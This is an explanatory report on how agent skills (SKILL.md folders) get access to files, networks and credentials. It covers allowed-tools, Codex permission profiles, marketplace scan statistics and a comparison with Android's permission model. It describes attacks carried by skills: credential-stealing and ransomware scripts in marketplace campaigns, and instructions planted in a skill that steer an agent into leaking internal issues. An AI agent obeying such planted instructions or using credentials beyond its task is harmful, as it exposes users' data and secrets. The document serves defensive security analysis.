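# Permissions and sandboxes for agent skills written in natural language

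## What is an agent skill, and with whose access does it act?

An agent skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts and reference files, that an AI agent loads for a particular kind of task. An agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read files, run commands and send data over a network. A skill might cover filling in PDF forms, reviewing code or deploying a website. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025, released it as an open standard that December and passed its stewardship to the Agentic AI Foundation, which is part of the Linux Foundation. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counts several dozen agent products that have adopted the format, including Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex.

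The instructions are ordinary prose, which creates a security problem. An operating system can check whether a program may open a given file, but not whether opening that file is part of "reviewing code". ChatGPT plugins, which OpenAI offered from 2023 until April 2024, avoided this problem by being far less flexible. Each came with a typed, machine-readable list of the requests it accepted, and its code ran on the plugin provider's servers. Li and colleagues attribute the low uptake of plugins partly to this list, which took programming expertise to write and could not express a long procedure. Skills have no such list, so anyone who can write down a procedure can publish one, and the format does not require the author to state what the procedure will access.

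### The folder, and how an agent loads it

Agent Skills' *Specification* requires a skill to contain only one file, SKILL.md. The file opens with a block of structured fields, called the frontmatter, followed by instructions in Markdown, a simple text format. The frontmatter must include a name of at most 64 characters and a description of at most 1,024 characters, which should cover what the skill does and when to use it. Optional fields include a free-text note on the environment the skill needs and the experimental allowed-tools field, which lists tools the agent may use without asking. The Markdown body has no prescribed format. The skill's folder can also hold scripts (commonly in Python, Bash or JavaScript), further documentation, and assets such as templates.

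*SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a more demanding, abstract definition of a skill as a tuple S = (C, π, T, R). C is the condition under which the skill applies, π a policy that maps observations and history to actions, T a stopping condition, and R a callable interface with a name, parameters and return types. In a SKILL.md file, the description has to serve as C and the prose body as π. The format supplies the name in R, but T exists only if the skill's author wrote down when to stop. A tool is a single operation with a fixed interface, so a program can check a call against its schema. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (Badhe, Shah and colleagues, 2026) accordingly rates tools as verifiable before use and skills as only partly verifiable.

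An invented example makes the loading easier to follow. Suppose a skill called release-notes has the description "write release notes from the commits since the last tag and share them with the team". (A commit is a recorded change to a project's files; a tag is a label that marks a released version.) It runs on a developer's laptop that holds a repository, a shell for running commands, and access tokens, the strings that online services accept in place of a password. The body adds advice on grouping and wording the changes, and nothing about access. A typical run goes like this:

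1. When the session starts, meaning one run of the agent, the agent software places the name and description of every installed skill in the model's context, the text from which the model works. This costs roughly 100 tokens of text per skill. Codex also lists each skill's file path and, as OpenAI's *Agent Skills* explains, shortens the descriptions if the list grows past about 2% of the context.
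2. The developer asks for a write-up of the new version, and the model compares the request with the descriptions. Most products leave this choice to the model's own judgment and do no keyword matching, according to Agent Skills, the project behind the standard, in its guide for agent developers. A user can usually also call a skill by name.
3. The agent reads the body of SKILL.md into the context. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the text then stays there for the rest of the session, as Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills* explains.
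4. The agent follows the instructions with the tools it has. It finds the last tag, runs `git log` to list the commits made since, drafts the notes, and sends them somewhere.

If the folder contains a script for one of these steps, the agent runs it and receives only its output. Anthropic's *Agent Skills* notes that this saves space in the context, because the code is never loaded there. It also means that the model normally acts on a result without having seen the program that produced it. Claude Code adds a feature outside the common standard that lets an author embed a command in SKILL.md. The software runs the command and pastes in the output before the model reads the file.

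### No new privilege, but new instructions

Installing release-notes copies a folder onto the laptop. The operating system creates no account for the skill and gives it no rights. The agent's process runs under the developer's user account, so when the agent runs a command, the system applies the same permissions as if she had typed it herself. The skill adds text that the model follows, but no new operating-system privileges. If the agent could read her SSH key (the file that logs her in to remote servers) before the installation, it can still read it afterwards, but a stranger's instructions now influence whether it does.

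Li and colleagues put this in set notation. Let 𝒜 be all the actions open to the agent, including file operations, network calls and starting other programs. Let 𝒟 be the part of 𝒜 declared in a skill's description and optional fields. At installation the user approves roughly 𝒟, but the skill's text can call for anything in 𝒜. They call the remainder, 𝒜 ∖ 𝒟, the consent gap. The approval also persists when the skill runs in a new session or its author changes the files. The notation is tidier than real skills, because it requires a description to specify a definite set of actions, which a phrase like "share them with the team" does not do.

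In December 2025, researchers at the security firm Cato Networks demonstrated the gap between what a skill's task requires and what its approval allows, using a skill presented as a GIF converter. Its script downloaded and ran MedusaLocker, ransomware that encrypts the victim's files, while returning harmless output to the agent.

The size of 𝒜 depends on the product. Skills that run through Anthropic's API sit in a container with no network access. Anthropic notes that skills in Claude Code have the same network access as any other program on the user's computer. By default, Codex starts with the network off, and an operating-system sandbox typically confines it to the current workspace, according to OpenAI's *Codex — full documentation* as of March 2026. The user's access is therefore the upper limit, and a session may have much less.

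Products also differ in how much weight the model should give a skill's text. Li and colleagues describe it as operator-level, the same level as the system prompt written by the agent's provider. OpenAI's *Skills* places it in the user prompt, where it has the same priority as the user's own instructions. This priority affects how readily the model complies, but not what the operating system permits. OpenAI still advises developers to treat skills as "privileged code and instructions", which seems right at either level.

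### The security terms, on one laptop

A *capability*, as used here, is a kind of action on a kind of resource, such as reading files or sending data over the network. A *permission* is a rule that allows a capability, denies it, or requires the agent to ask the user first. A *manifest* is a machine-readable list of the permissions that a program or skill requests; release-notes has none. A *sandbox* is an enforced limit on what running code can reach. Unlike a manifest alone, it limits the code even if nobody has read the skill's instructions.

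The tokens on the developer's laptop are an example of *ambient authority*, access that anything in the session can use without a specific grant. If the shell's environment holds a token for the company's chat service, every command the agent starts inherits it. That includes `git log`, which doesn't need the token, and any script in the skill's folder, which might use it. The opposing principle is *least privilege*, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). It holds that every program should run with only the privileges its job requires. Applying it to release-notes means knowing what that skill's job requires, which is recorded only in an English sentence.

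A rule about tools does not solve this problem. Badhe and colleagues propose that a skill may activate only if 𝒯ₛ ⊆ 𝒯permitted, where 𝒯ₛ is the set of tools the skill declares and 𝒯permitted is the set the current context allows. Release-notes would pass this check with a single declared tool, the shell. Without a sandbox, the shell can reach every file and host that the developer can, so the check would restrict almost nothing.

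Norm Hardy described the resulting failure in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). A compiler had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there, and the same directory held the billing file. A user without permission to change that file named it as the destination for debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the billing data. The compiler had used its own authority on a name that somebody else supplied. An agent with a skill is in much the same position, since it uses the developer's authority on files and hosts named by the skill's author, although the skill's author supplies a whole procedure rather than just a file name.

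### What the sentence leaves open

The description of release-notes probably sounds complete to a member of the developer's team, because she knows where the team talks and which account it uses. The file contains neither detail, so an agent, or anyone writing a permission list for the skill, has to fill them in.

| Left open | A narrow reading | A wide reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which files | Commit messages in this repository, plus one new file for the notes | The full text of every change, linked issues, and configuration files that explain them |
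| Which host | The chat server the company runs | An outside mail service, or a public release page |
| Which credential | A token that can post to one channel | The developer's main token for the code host, which can also delete repositories |
| Which recipients | The five people who work on the project | Everyone on a mailing list that includes customers |

Both columns fit the sentence. The verb "share" is also loose, since it covers both leaving a draft for review and publishing immediately. A skill's author can set narrower limits in the body, and some do. For example, a sample PDF skill in Li and colleagues lets the agent read any PDF in the current directory and write to an output folder. But these limits are only guidance to the model. If the model or a script doesn't follow them, nothing prevents the action unless something outside the skill enforces the same limits.

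### Marketplaces, malice and carelessness

Most users will not write their own skills. Within months of the format's release, public marketplaces offered large numbers of them, and the major marketplaces require no security review before publication. A scan by Liu and colleagues, published in January 2026, covered 42,447 skills. A later scan by the firm Air Security covered 142,836, and by August 2026 Li and colleagues put the marketplaces at hundreds of thousands of packages. Each scan covers only what its group collected, so the totals show growth but don't give a reliable rate. Installation counts are less reliable still. A malicious skill on the marketplace skills.sh recorded over 1.7 million installations during July 2026, but Li and colleagues list ranking manipulation among that campaign's methods, and some of the total may come from automated accounts.

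The best-known attack is ClawHavoc, a campaign against ClawHub, the main marketplace for the OpenClaw agent. Koi Security began auditing ClawHub in late January 2026 and disclosed the campaign on 1 February. The attackers published skills with names similar to those of popular ones and inflated their download counts and ratings. Once installed, the skills deployed macOS and Windows programs that stole API keys, SSH keys, browser passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. Publishing a skill required only a SKILL.md file and an account more than a week old. Counts of the malicious skills vary by source and date. Li and colleagues cite an Antiy CERT analysis that had counted at least 1,184 by 5 February, from twelve accounts, one of which had contributed 677. Jiang and colleagues write of "nearly 1,200".

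Those skills were written to do harm, but release-notes could do damage without any malicious intent. Its writer, tired of failed logins, might add an instruction to try each token in the environment until one works, and to post in the largest channel the agent can find. The skill would still serve its stated purpose. But it would also use credentials the job does not need and show unreleased plans to people outside the team, though how far that counts as excess may depend on what the user asked for.

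Attackers can also exploit a skill that was written carelessly. Language models that help write skills sometimes invent the names of software packages, and Aikido Security found skills whose install commands used invented names that attackers had since registered. Air Security's scan found that 17,822 skills, about one in eight, refer the agent to outside instructions that somebody could later change. Most of their authors presumably meant only to link to documentation.

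Malicious and careless authors call for partly different remedies. Checking publishers' identities and removing bad listings works against people who intend to steal, but a careless author would pass the identity check. An enforced limit on what the skill's commands can reach helps in both cases because it does not depend on the author's motives. A declaration from an honest author can be useful, even if it has mistakes, but a thief will declare whatever gets the skill installed. Since the problems are separate, the number of malicious skills on ClawHub in February 2026 cannot be used to estimate how many honest ones reach further than their work requires.

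## What can a skill's file declare today, and how accurate are the declarations?

The current Agent Skills specification requires two frontmatter fields, name and description, and allows four optional ones: license, compatibility, metadata and allowed-tools. None of the six lists the files, hosts or credentials that a skill will use, although a reader could easily mistake compatibility, metadata or allowed-tools for such a list.

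The compatibility field is a free-text note of up to 500 characters on the skill's environment. One official example is "Requires git, docker, jq, and access to the internet". A person can learn from this that the skill goes online, but not which hosts it contacts, and a program can't reliably compare a sentence with the contents of a folder. The metadata field is an arbitrary map from names to values, where products can put whatever the standard leaves out. The allowed-tools field is a space-separated list of tools that are "pre-approved to run".

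Simon Willison (2025), a software developer, reviewed the specification on its release and called it "quite heavily under-specified", citing metadata as an example. According to Agent Skills, support for the experimental allowed-tools field may vary between products. Its validator checks that the frontmatter is well formed and follows the naming rules, but a skill can pass with a tool list unrelated to its scripts.

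### What allowed-tools does

In Claude Code, according to Anthropic's documentation, the `allowed-tools` field lets the agent use the listed tools without confirmation prompts during the turn that invokes the skill. Despite its name, the field does not limit the agent to those tools, and "every tool remains callable". The grant ends when the user sends her next message, even though the skill's instructions stay in the context. Her own settings override the list if they deny a tool or require a prompt for it.

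The release-notes skill could open like this:

```yaml
---
name: release-notes
description: Write release notes from the commits since the last tag and share them with the team.
compatibility: Requires git and access to the team's chat service
allowed-tools: Bash(git describe *) Bash(git log *)
---
```

The two rules cover shell commands that begin with `git describe`, which finds the last tag, and `git log`, so the agent can collect the commits without interrupting the developer. When it tries to post the notes, Claude Code asks her first, unless her settings already allow the command. The block doesn't identify the chat server, the channel or the token. The skill's author could avoid that prompt too by adding `Bash(curl *)`, a rule for a general program that sends data over the web, but this would pre-approve requests to every host and still not name a token. The `git log` rule also lets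 the agent write files, because the command has an option that writes its output to any file the caller chooses.

Anthropic's own example skills vary in how much they pre-approve. One draws charts and pre-approves a single script in its own folder. Another draws a map of a codebase and also runs a single script, but its list contains `Bash(python3 *)`, which pre-approves any Python program. The narrower rule is better, but it controls only which command skips the prompt, not what the script does once it is running.

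The allowed-tools field matters more when a skill contains embedded commands, which Claude Code runs before the model reads the file. These commands never trigger a permission prompt. In the ordinary mode, Claude Code checks each command against the permission rules and abandons the skill unless the result is "allow". An entry in allowed-tools can produce that result, so a skill's author can write both a command and its approval.

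In August 2026, Anthropic documented that the allowed-tools list of a skill stored in a code repository took effect only after the user accepted a dialog saying she trusted the folder. By October, Anthropic's documentation had reversed this. Claude Code now applies the list even in a non-interactive run in a folder the user has never trusted, and Anthropic advises her to review the allowed-tools field beforehand. An organisation can make Claude Code ignore the lists through a central setting. On a user's own machine, Claude Code does not run commands embedded in skills it downloads from her claude.ai account, but it still applies their tool lists, subject to the normal permission checks.

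### Other fields and other products

Claude Code does have a restricting field, disallowed-tools, which removes the listed tools while the skill is active, again only until the user's next message. It isn't one of the six standard fields, and claude.ai and Anthropic's Skills API reject an upload that contains it, so an author who uses it can't distribute the skill through either. Claude Code ignores a misspelled field without reporting an error, and if the whole block is malformed, it loads the skill with no fields set. A typo in allowed-tools therefore only causes a few extra prompts for the user, while a typo in disallowed-tools leaves the listed tools available, perhaps without anyone noticing.

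GitHub's Copilot CLI apparently interprets `allowed-tools` much as Claude Code does. According to *allowed-tools*, an independent page of tips for Copilot CLI users, listed tools run without a prompt and the rest still require one. Products agree less on fields outside the standard. *Frontmatter Compatibility*, a third-party comparison, warns that products silently ignore fields that belong to another platform.

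Some smaller platforms have added their own fields. In GSV's *Skills Frontmatter Reference*, an author can use metadata to list capabilities that the host must provide, and the platform leaves the skill out of the model's prompt if the host lacks one. The list sets only a minimum, so a host that offers far more also qualifies. The format in *skill md*, the documentation of another small agent product, is closer to a manifest. It has an optional permissions field, where an author can write `shell: deny`, and a field naming the credentials the skill may read, such as `github_token`. Release-notes could use both fields, but neither would have any effect if a user copied the file into Claude Code.

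### Permission profiles in Codex

In early 2026, OpenAI went further with the pull request *feat(skills): add permission profiles from openai.yaml metadata*, which let an author state a skill's permissions in a settings file separate from SKILL.md. The new section covered network access, the folders the skill reads and writes, and some access specific to macOS. The example turns on network access and lists `./data` for reading and `./output` for writing. This was a full manifest, and OpenAI planned to connect it to Codex's sandbox in a follow-up and add a prompt before Codex ran any program from a skill's folder.

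By late February, one of the routes by which Codex runs skill scripts gave a script exactly the permissions its skill declared. Originally, a skill with an empty permissions section got a read-only sandbox. Celia Chen then loosened this rule by making Codex treat an empty section as absent, so the script ran under whatever sandbox the session already had. The change survives in *Agent IDE*, a public copy of the Codex code. Chen's reason was that this was more intuitive, which is probably true, but the change also removed the simplest way for an author to declare that a skill needs no special permissions.

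Codex also changed how it treated skills that did declare file or network permissions. Those permissions had replaced the session's sandbox, but Codex now added them to it. An author could no longer narrow a script's access by listing only `./output`, because the declaration now granted access, much as allowed-tools does.

At the end of March the developers also removed the macOS part. The Codex developer bolinfest (2026) explained in *permissions* that a profile should describe only "the per-command permissions we still want to grant dynamically".

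OpenAI now uses "permission profile" to mean settings that a user or administrator controls. OpenAI's *Permissions* lists three built-in profiles: one is read-only, one allows writing in the workspace, and one removes the local sandbox restrictions. Users can define others. *Codex Permission Profiles*, the beta announcement on OpenAI's developer forum, also describes rules that can deny access to particular files, limit network access by domain and block whatever an administrator has not listed. These rules are much stronger than a line of frontmatter because the operating system enforces them. However, the skill's author doesn't write them, and they don't depend on which skill is running. It is unclear whether Codex still reads a permissions section from a skill's folder.

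### What authors declare

Most skill authors leave out the tool list. For *Beyond Maliciousness*, Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) scanned 6,309 skill listings from 2,392 publishers on two marketplaces, skillsmp and ClawHub, between 28 July and 25 August 2026. They deliberately excluded the most popular skills, which already attract scrutiny, and those that nobody installs, so the percentages below don't represent either marketplace as a whole. One publisher contributed 266 of the listings.

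For each listing, a language model read every file and recorded the capabilities it found evidence of. The model was Claude Haiku 4.5 for most listings and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 518. An agent then ran all but three of the skills in an isolated sandbox, and a Google model assessed most of the recorded runs. Earlier studies had run only skills flagged by a first pass. Pandey and colleagues also ran harmless-looking skills, so they can compare whether a skill is malicious with how much it can access across the same listings.

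Metano Labs, where three of the five authors work, built and operates the scanner. No outside party has evaluated it, and there was no independent set of correct labels to test it against. The company has not released the prompts, the scoring rubric or the underlying scans, so nobody else can currently reproduce the numbers, though they may still be correct.

Half the listings showed evidence of shell execution. The shares were 35% for reading files, 31% each for writing files and network access, and 13% for credentials. Seven in ten listings (4,431) had at least one capability that the scanner classed as elevated. A shell can do most of these other things too, so the lower percentages probably understate what these skills could do.

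The declarations cover far less. Of the 6,061 listings with readable frontmatter, 770 (12.7%) listed any tool in allowed-tools. Pandey and colleagues compared these lists with the capabilities the model had inferred, using the five classes of capability that both could express:

- 457 listings (59%) under-declared, meaning that the skill could do something the list omitted.
- 304 (39%) over-declared, meaning that the list covered something for which the skill showed no evidence.
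- 166 (22%) matched.

The first two groups share 157 listings, which omitted one class and over-declared another. The comparison leaves out the two classes a security reviewer would most want to see, credentials and environment variables (named values, often including tokens, that a program inherits from its session). The field has no terms for either, so including them would have made every listing look under-declared.

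The 59% measures how badly the field would work as a manifest, not how many authors made a mistake. Under the specification, an author who lists only a file-reading tool is saying that reading may go ahead without a prompt, not that the skill never uses the shell. The version of release-notes above would very likely count as under-declared, because it posts over the network and lists only two git commands. But leaving the posting command off the list was the cautious choice, since the developer still gets asked before the skill posts.

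Over-declaration affects the session more directly than under-declaration because, as Pandey and colleagues point out, it removes permission prompts for tools the skill doesn't appear to need. It is also less common, occurring in 304 listings, or about 5% of those with readable frontmatter.

Skill authors mostly omitted shell execution and network access, and they mostly over-declared file reading. Android apps, browser extensions and voice assistants, by contrast, tend to request more permissions than they need. The researchers attribute the difference to enforcement: a program on those platforms couldn't use what it hadn't requested, whereas a skill can still use a tool it hasn't declared.

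These findings depend on the model having inferred the capabilities correctly. Pandey and colleagues describe human checks of their threat verdicts, but none of the capability labels. They offer some support from the sandbox, where 91 of the declaring listings used at least one comparable capability and 54 of those used one they had not declared. This support is weak because most skills ran once, with no comparison run, so an action might have come from the agent itself. In the smaller group that did have comparison runs, shell commands and environment reads appeared in every comparison run. Across the whole sample, the sandbox recorded shell use for 518 listings and environment reads for the same number, which suggests that many of these events were part of the agent's own routine.

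The sandbox also misses some behavior. One family of skills includes a setup script that permanently changes the agent's configuration, but the agent never ran the script because no other file in those skills refers to it.

### The two marketplaces

Authors on ClawHub declare tools nearly twice as often as authors on skillsmp, and their lists fit their skills much less well.

| | skillsmp | ClawHub |
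| --- | --- | --- |
| Listings scanned | 3,947 | 2,362 |
| With readable frontmatter | 3,865 | 2,196 |
| Listing any tool | 382 (9.9%) | 388 (17.7%) |
| Under-declared, among those | 31% | 88% |
| Carrying risk | 39.0% | 65.6% |
| Any sign of malicious intent | 6.6% | 3.6% |

A listing "carries risk" here if its exposure is medium or higher, or if the model recorded a risk when reading its files. Pandey and colleagues don't explain the gap in accuracy. It may exist because ClawHub holds fewer skills that consist of harmless prose. A skill that does more has more to declare, so a short list covers a smaller part of it. Publishers' habits may also matter, since publishers average 4.1 listings on skillsmp and 1.7 on ClawHub. Whatever the cause, a marketplace can't assume that declarations are accurate because they are common.

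The rate in the last row, for ClawHub, is the least stable. It was 6.3% when the sample included 862 ClawHub listings and fell to 3.6% after the researchers added 1,500 more. They decline to rank the marketplaces' security based on these figures.

Download counts and stars don't help users choose a low-risk skill. The share of listings carrying risk rises from 35.5% in the lowest popularity band to 42.6% in the highest on skillsmp, and from 62.4% to 69.6% on ClawHub, presumably because widely used skills do more. Signs of malice show no trend on skillsmp, but on ClawHub they are somewhat rarer in the highest band than in the lowest.

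### Exposure without malice

Whether a skill is malicious and how far it can reach are largely different questions, and Pandey and colleagues scored them separately. Their threat score measures evidence of malicious intent, with "suspicious" starting at 0.50 and "malicious" at 0.70. Their exposure score runs from zero to ten and combines the reach of a skill's capabilities with features that extend that reach, such as autonomy and memory.

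| Exposure level | Benign verdict | Suspicious | Malicious | All listings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Critical | 561 | 34 | 154 | 749 |
| High | 745 | 75 | 52 | 872 |
| Medium | 1,007 | 23 | 0 | 1,030 |
| Low | 3,658 | 0 | 0 | 3,658 |
| All levels | 5,971 | 132 | 206 | 6,309 |

Every suspicious or malicious listing has at least medium exposure, but 1,306 of the 1,621 listings at the two highest exposure levels (about four in five) have a benign verdict. A marketplace that removed everything the scanner flagged would therefore keep most of the skills at those levels.

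Some of the benign verdicts could be wrong. Reviewers read 140 randomly chosen benign listings in full and found no missed threat, which puts the miss rate below about 2.1% with 95% confidence. At that rate, up to about 125 threats could have been missed among 5,971 listings. A random sample of this size would include only about thirty listings from the two highest exposure levels, so it gives less assurance about that group than about benign listings overall.

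The flagged listings are even less certain. Human review of them was unfinished, so no figure exists for how many are malicious, and a second scan of 89 listings matched the first verdict in 84% of cases. About a third of the listings with any sign of malice are openly published tools for attacking computer systems. Security testers use such tools legitimately, and whether they belong in a marketplace is a question of policy.

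A skill can have a high exposure score without being over-privileged. One that deploys a website needs a shell, a network connection and a credential, so it would score high even if it used each of them properly. At least 1,250 other listings have an elevated capability but an exposure score of zero. Combinations of capabilities are more informative than single ones. Pandey and colleagues found 397 listings with access to both credentials and the network, and 628 that combined private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. These combinations could allow a leak, although the researchers observed no data leaving when they scanned the files. They suggest that marketplaces review such listings by hand, which seems feasible at these numbers.

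The model also classified 776 listings as extending the agent's authority beyond the task. This count is a closer measure of over-privilege, but it depends on one model's assessment of what each task requires. Of the 3,339 listings that at least one of the scan's two stages flagged for any kind of risk, both stages flagged only 978. This is partly because the run exposed data moving to places the text didn't mention, while only the reading stage could find risks in parts of a skill that the agent never used.

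### Proposals for new fields

Four discussions in the standard's repository each propose an addition to the frontmatter. The proposed additions are a field for credentials, a field for capabilities, a field for required permissions, and a block describing the environment the skill needs. All four discussions were still open in late August 2026, according to Pandey and colleagues. A similar proposal for an authorisation manifest exists for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to outside tools.

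The OWASP Foundation, known for its lists of common software security risks, published an Agentic Skills Top 10 in 2026. Several of its remedies require a permission manifest that a reviewer can inspect, but the skill standard doesn't provide one. This gap affects over-privileged skills, which were the largest category when the study's risk findings were sorted by the OWASP list, with 1,051 findings, ahead of supply-chain compromise with 799.

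New fields would let skill authors be more exact, but it is unclear whether authors would use them that way. Seven in eight now leave out the existing field for listing tools. Pandey and colleagues propose that the marketplace or an independent assessor derive a profile from the skill's files, tie it to the version inspected and sign it, but they have not built such a system. A signed profile could go out of date even if nobody edits the skill, because 2,830 of the 2,871 listings that depend on outside software leave at least one package's version unpinned.

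For release-notes, a credentials field would be an improvement because the author could then state that the skill needs a token for the chat service. But she couldn't state what that token permits. One developer's token might allow posting to a single channel, while another's might allow reading every private conversation in the company.

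## How does Android bound an app, and which of its assumptions do skills break?

Android is an obvious model for a skill manifest because it faces a similar problem. It runs programs written by strangers, which a user may install from any store, and it doesn't require anyone to vet them first. Android's familiar permission lists limit an app only because each app has its own identity, and something outside the app checks that identity when the app asks for a protected resource.

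### From the manifest to a refused call

Suppose a walking app records the user's route and needs the phone's location.

1. The developer signs the app's package with a private key. At installation, Android gives the app its own user ID, a number that Linux ordinarily uses to tell people's accounts apart, and runs the app in its own process. As the Android Open Source Project's *Application Sandbox* explains, the kernel (the core of the operating system) then keeps the app out of other apps' data.
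2. The package contains a manifest, a file called AndroidManifest.xml, in which the developer has listed the location permission. According to the Android Open Source Project's *App security*, an app starts with access to a limited range of resources and has to declare anything further there.
3. The user presses "start recording". The app finds that it doesn't yet have the permission and calls a function that makes Android show a dialog. Android stores the user's answer under the app's user ID.
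4. The app calls the location service, which runs in a separate process. Binder, Android's channel for calls between processes, supplies the caller's user ID, and the service looks up whether that ID holds the permission.
5. If it doesn't, the call typically fails with a security exception. The same happens if the developer never listed the permission.

The service checks permissions itself because "no app code can be trusted" (Android Open Source Project, *Android permissions for system developers*). The app's programming language doesn't change its limits, because compiled native code runs under the same user ID and kernel rules.

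Android asks the user about only some permissions. *The Android Platform Security Model* (Mayrhofer, Vander Stoep and colleagues, 2019) sorts permissions into five classes, each granted in a different way.

| Class | Example | How an app gets it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | Using the internet | Android grants it at installation |
| Runtime ("dangerous") | Location, contacts, microphone | The user agrees in a dialog |
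| Special access | Installing other packages | The user switches it on in the settings |
| Privileged | Carrier billing | The device maker grants it to a preinstalled app |
| Signature | Configuring network interfaces | The app carries the same signing key as the component that defines the permission |

Internet access, in the first row, matters for skills because Android grants it without a dialog and for every host. The permission is mainly useful for auditing, since anyone can list the apps that can send data out. An Android manifest for release-notes would therefore show that the skill uses the network but not who receives the notes, so it would add little to the skill's description.

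The Android Open Source Project's *9.1. Permissions*, part of the compatibility rules, requires device makers to enforce every permission as documented and not to omit or alter any. The skill standard has no such rule for allowed-tools, which products may support or ignore.

### Did people read the permission screens?

Before Android 6.0, released in 2015, users saw the full list of an app's permissions at installation and had to accept all of them or give up the app. According to Android Developers, they could revoke a permission later only by uninstalling the app. *App security* still argues for this design on the grounds that users at installation haven't committed to the app and can compare it with others, while constant prompts train people to press "OK".

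Early studies found that few Android users paid attention to or understood the permissions shown at installation. In *Android Permissions: User Attention, Comprehension, and Behavior* (2012), Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues surveyed 308 users online and observed 25 more in a laboratory. In both groups, 17% paid attention to permissions when installing an app. Only 3% of survey respondents answered all three comprehension questions correctly. Patrick Gage Kelley and colleagues interviewed 20 users for *A Conundrum of Permissions* (2012) and also found that most did not understand the permission screens. The samples were small and limited to early Android users, but the findings agree. Mayrhofer and colleagues likewise attribute the change in Android 6.0 to users not being equipped to decide at installation.

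Since then, apps have had to request the riskier permissions while running. Android 10 added the option of allowing location access only while the app is in use, and Android 11 added one-time grants. The guide for system developers advises that a request should follow from something the user has just done, so that the user expects the dialog. If the user refuses an app's requests too many times, Android denies later ones automatically.

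Bram Bonné and colleagues studied the newer dialogs in *Exploring Decision Making with Android's Runtime Permission Dialogs Using In-Context Surveys* (2017). They followed 157 people for six weeks and asked them about their decisions right after they made them. Participants accepted 84% of requests, but that rate alone doesn't show whether apps mostly ask for sensible things or people mostly say yes regardless.

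The large majority of users didn't read the old permission screens, but their apps still couldn't read contacts without the contacts permission, because Android checked for it whether or not the user had read the screen. A skill manifest that nothing enforces would protect only the people who read it, and the Android studies suggest they would be a minority.

### Four things Android can take for granted

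**Android assumes it can identify which app is acting.** Its check starts from the calling app's user ID, which the app cannot forge. In a skill session, the commands `git log` and `curl` both run under the developer's user ID, whichever skill suggested them. Mayrhofer and colleagues describe this as the traditional desktop arrangement, in which a program has all the rights of the logged-in user. Under that arrangement, ransomware can rewrite the user's files because the user is allowed to rewrite them.

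Running the agent on Android wouldn't isolate its skills from one another, because they would all share the agent's single user ID. The closest thing to a skill on Android is probably a software library inside an app. Android Developers' *Permissions on Android* warns developers that when they include a library, they also inherit its permission requirements. Android ordinarily draws no boundary between an app and its libraries, so a library can use whatever the user has granted to the app. An advertising library in the walking app could read the location that the user shared for route recording. The app's developer chooses its libraries, whereas the user of an agent picks the skills herself, often after reading one line about each.

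Skills that share an identity also share their permissions. If one skill may read customer records and another may post to the web, a session that holds both permissions can post customer records to the web, although neither skill's list allows it. Separate user IDs prevent this on Android unless the two apps cooperate. Preventing it for skills would require working out which skill caused an action, which is itself difficult.

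**The program is fixed before it runs.** An Android package is signed, so changing the program requires a new package. The code may take different branches, but a given call always means the same thing. The body of SKILL.md has no fixed meaning. An agent asked to share the release notes might use `curl` on Monday, write a short Python script on Tuesday, and use a mail program it finds on the laptop on Wednesday. A permission list based on Monday's run would block the agent on Tuesday, and one based on all three runs would be much wider than any single run needs.

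Android's enforcement doesn't depend on this assumption, though. Mayrhofer and colleagues point out that apps can be written in any language, so Android can't rely on compile-time checks for security and has to enforce it at the boundary of the running app. That boundary can contain an unpredictable program as well as a predictable one, but the model's variability makes it harder to decide in advance how wide the boundary should be.

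**Android apps reach sensitive resources through a known list of calls.** Android Developers' *Manifest.permission* reference page lists permissions individually, with separate entries for approximate location and background location. Android gives apps no call for some functions, such as direct control of the SIM card. An app can also start a native program, but that program runs under the app's user ID and is subject to the same checks.

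An agent with a shell reaches most resources through that one tool, so tool-level rules can do little to distinguish between them. The operating system still has a finite list to check, because it handles each file the command opens and each address it contacts. A check there works whether the agent uses `curl` or Python, but it has less information about what the agent is doing. For example, a message to the release channel and a request for somebody's private conversations may both appear as encrypted traffic to the same chat server.

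**Android assumes that the checker is outside the program and that the program can only do harm by calling something.** Skills break the first half of this assumption when their limits are written only in SKILL.md, because nothing outside the skill checks them. Products that prompt the user or run commands in a sandbox add an outside checker, so this half can be repaired.

Pan, Sun and colleagues (2026) observe in *SkillGuard* that a skill can alter the agent's reasoning before the agent calls any tool. Suppose the release-notes skill tells the agent that issues labelled "internal" are fine to share with anyone. An hour after posting her notes, the developer asks in the same session for an update to send to customers. She doesn't mention the skill, but its text is still in the context, and the agent includes two internal issues. The agent made only calls that she had allowed. The leak came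 from an instruction the agent had read earlier, and no service could refuse that reading because it wasn't a call.

Android's threat model includes apps that imitate another app's screen to trick a person into typing a password. A permission list does little against these apps, just as it does little against harmful instructions in a skill. But the parallel is weak, because the app has to deceive a person, who may notice, while a skill's text is addressed to the model, which is supposed to follow it.

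### Why apps ask for too much and skills declare too little

A year before the attention study, Felt and colleagues measured how accurately Android developers fill in the manifest, in *Android Permissions Demystified* (2011). The documentation for Android 2.2 listed the permissions required for only 78 methods, so they modified Android to log its permission checks, ran automated tests, and found 1,259 calls that triggered a check. Their tool, Stowaway, searched compiled apps for these calls and compared the permissions they required with the ones in the manifest.

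About a third of the 940 apps studied requested more permissions than they used, and more than half of those requested only one extra. The researchers concluded that developers mostly tried to request the minimum but failed because the documentation was poor. Some developers had copied a permission from an online forum or requested one because its name sounded relevant.

Android developers are more likely to declare permissions an app doesn't need than to omit ones it does, because testing reveals only the omissions. If a needed permission is missing, a feature fails, usually on the developer's own phone, and she fixes it before release. An unneeded permission may put off a few careful users, but the app still works and shows no error.

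A skill's allowed-tools field doesn't apply that pressure. An author who leaves out the shell, or the whole field, risks only an extra permission prompt, which helps explain why 59% of the skills that declare tools list less than they can do. Pandey and colleagues also notice that authors tend to over-list capabilities they can name concretely, such as reading files, and to miss diffuse ones, such as outbound connections. This might be a second cause, and it would outlast the first if the field were enforced.

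The comparison with Android isn't exact, since allowed-tools was never meant as a request for access. The incentive argument still holds for any new skill field that is meant to describe access but isn't enforced.

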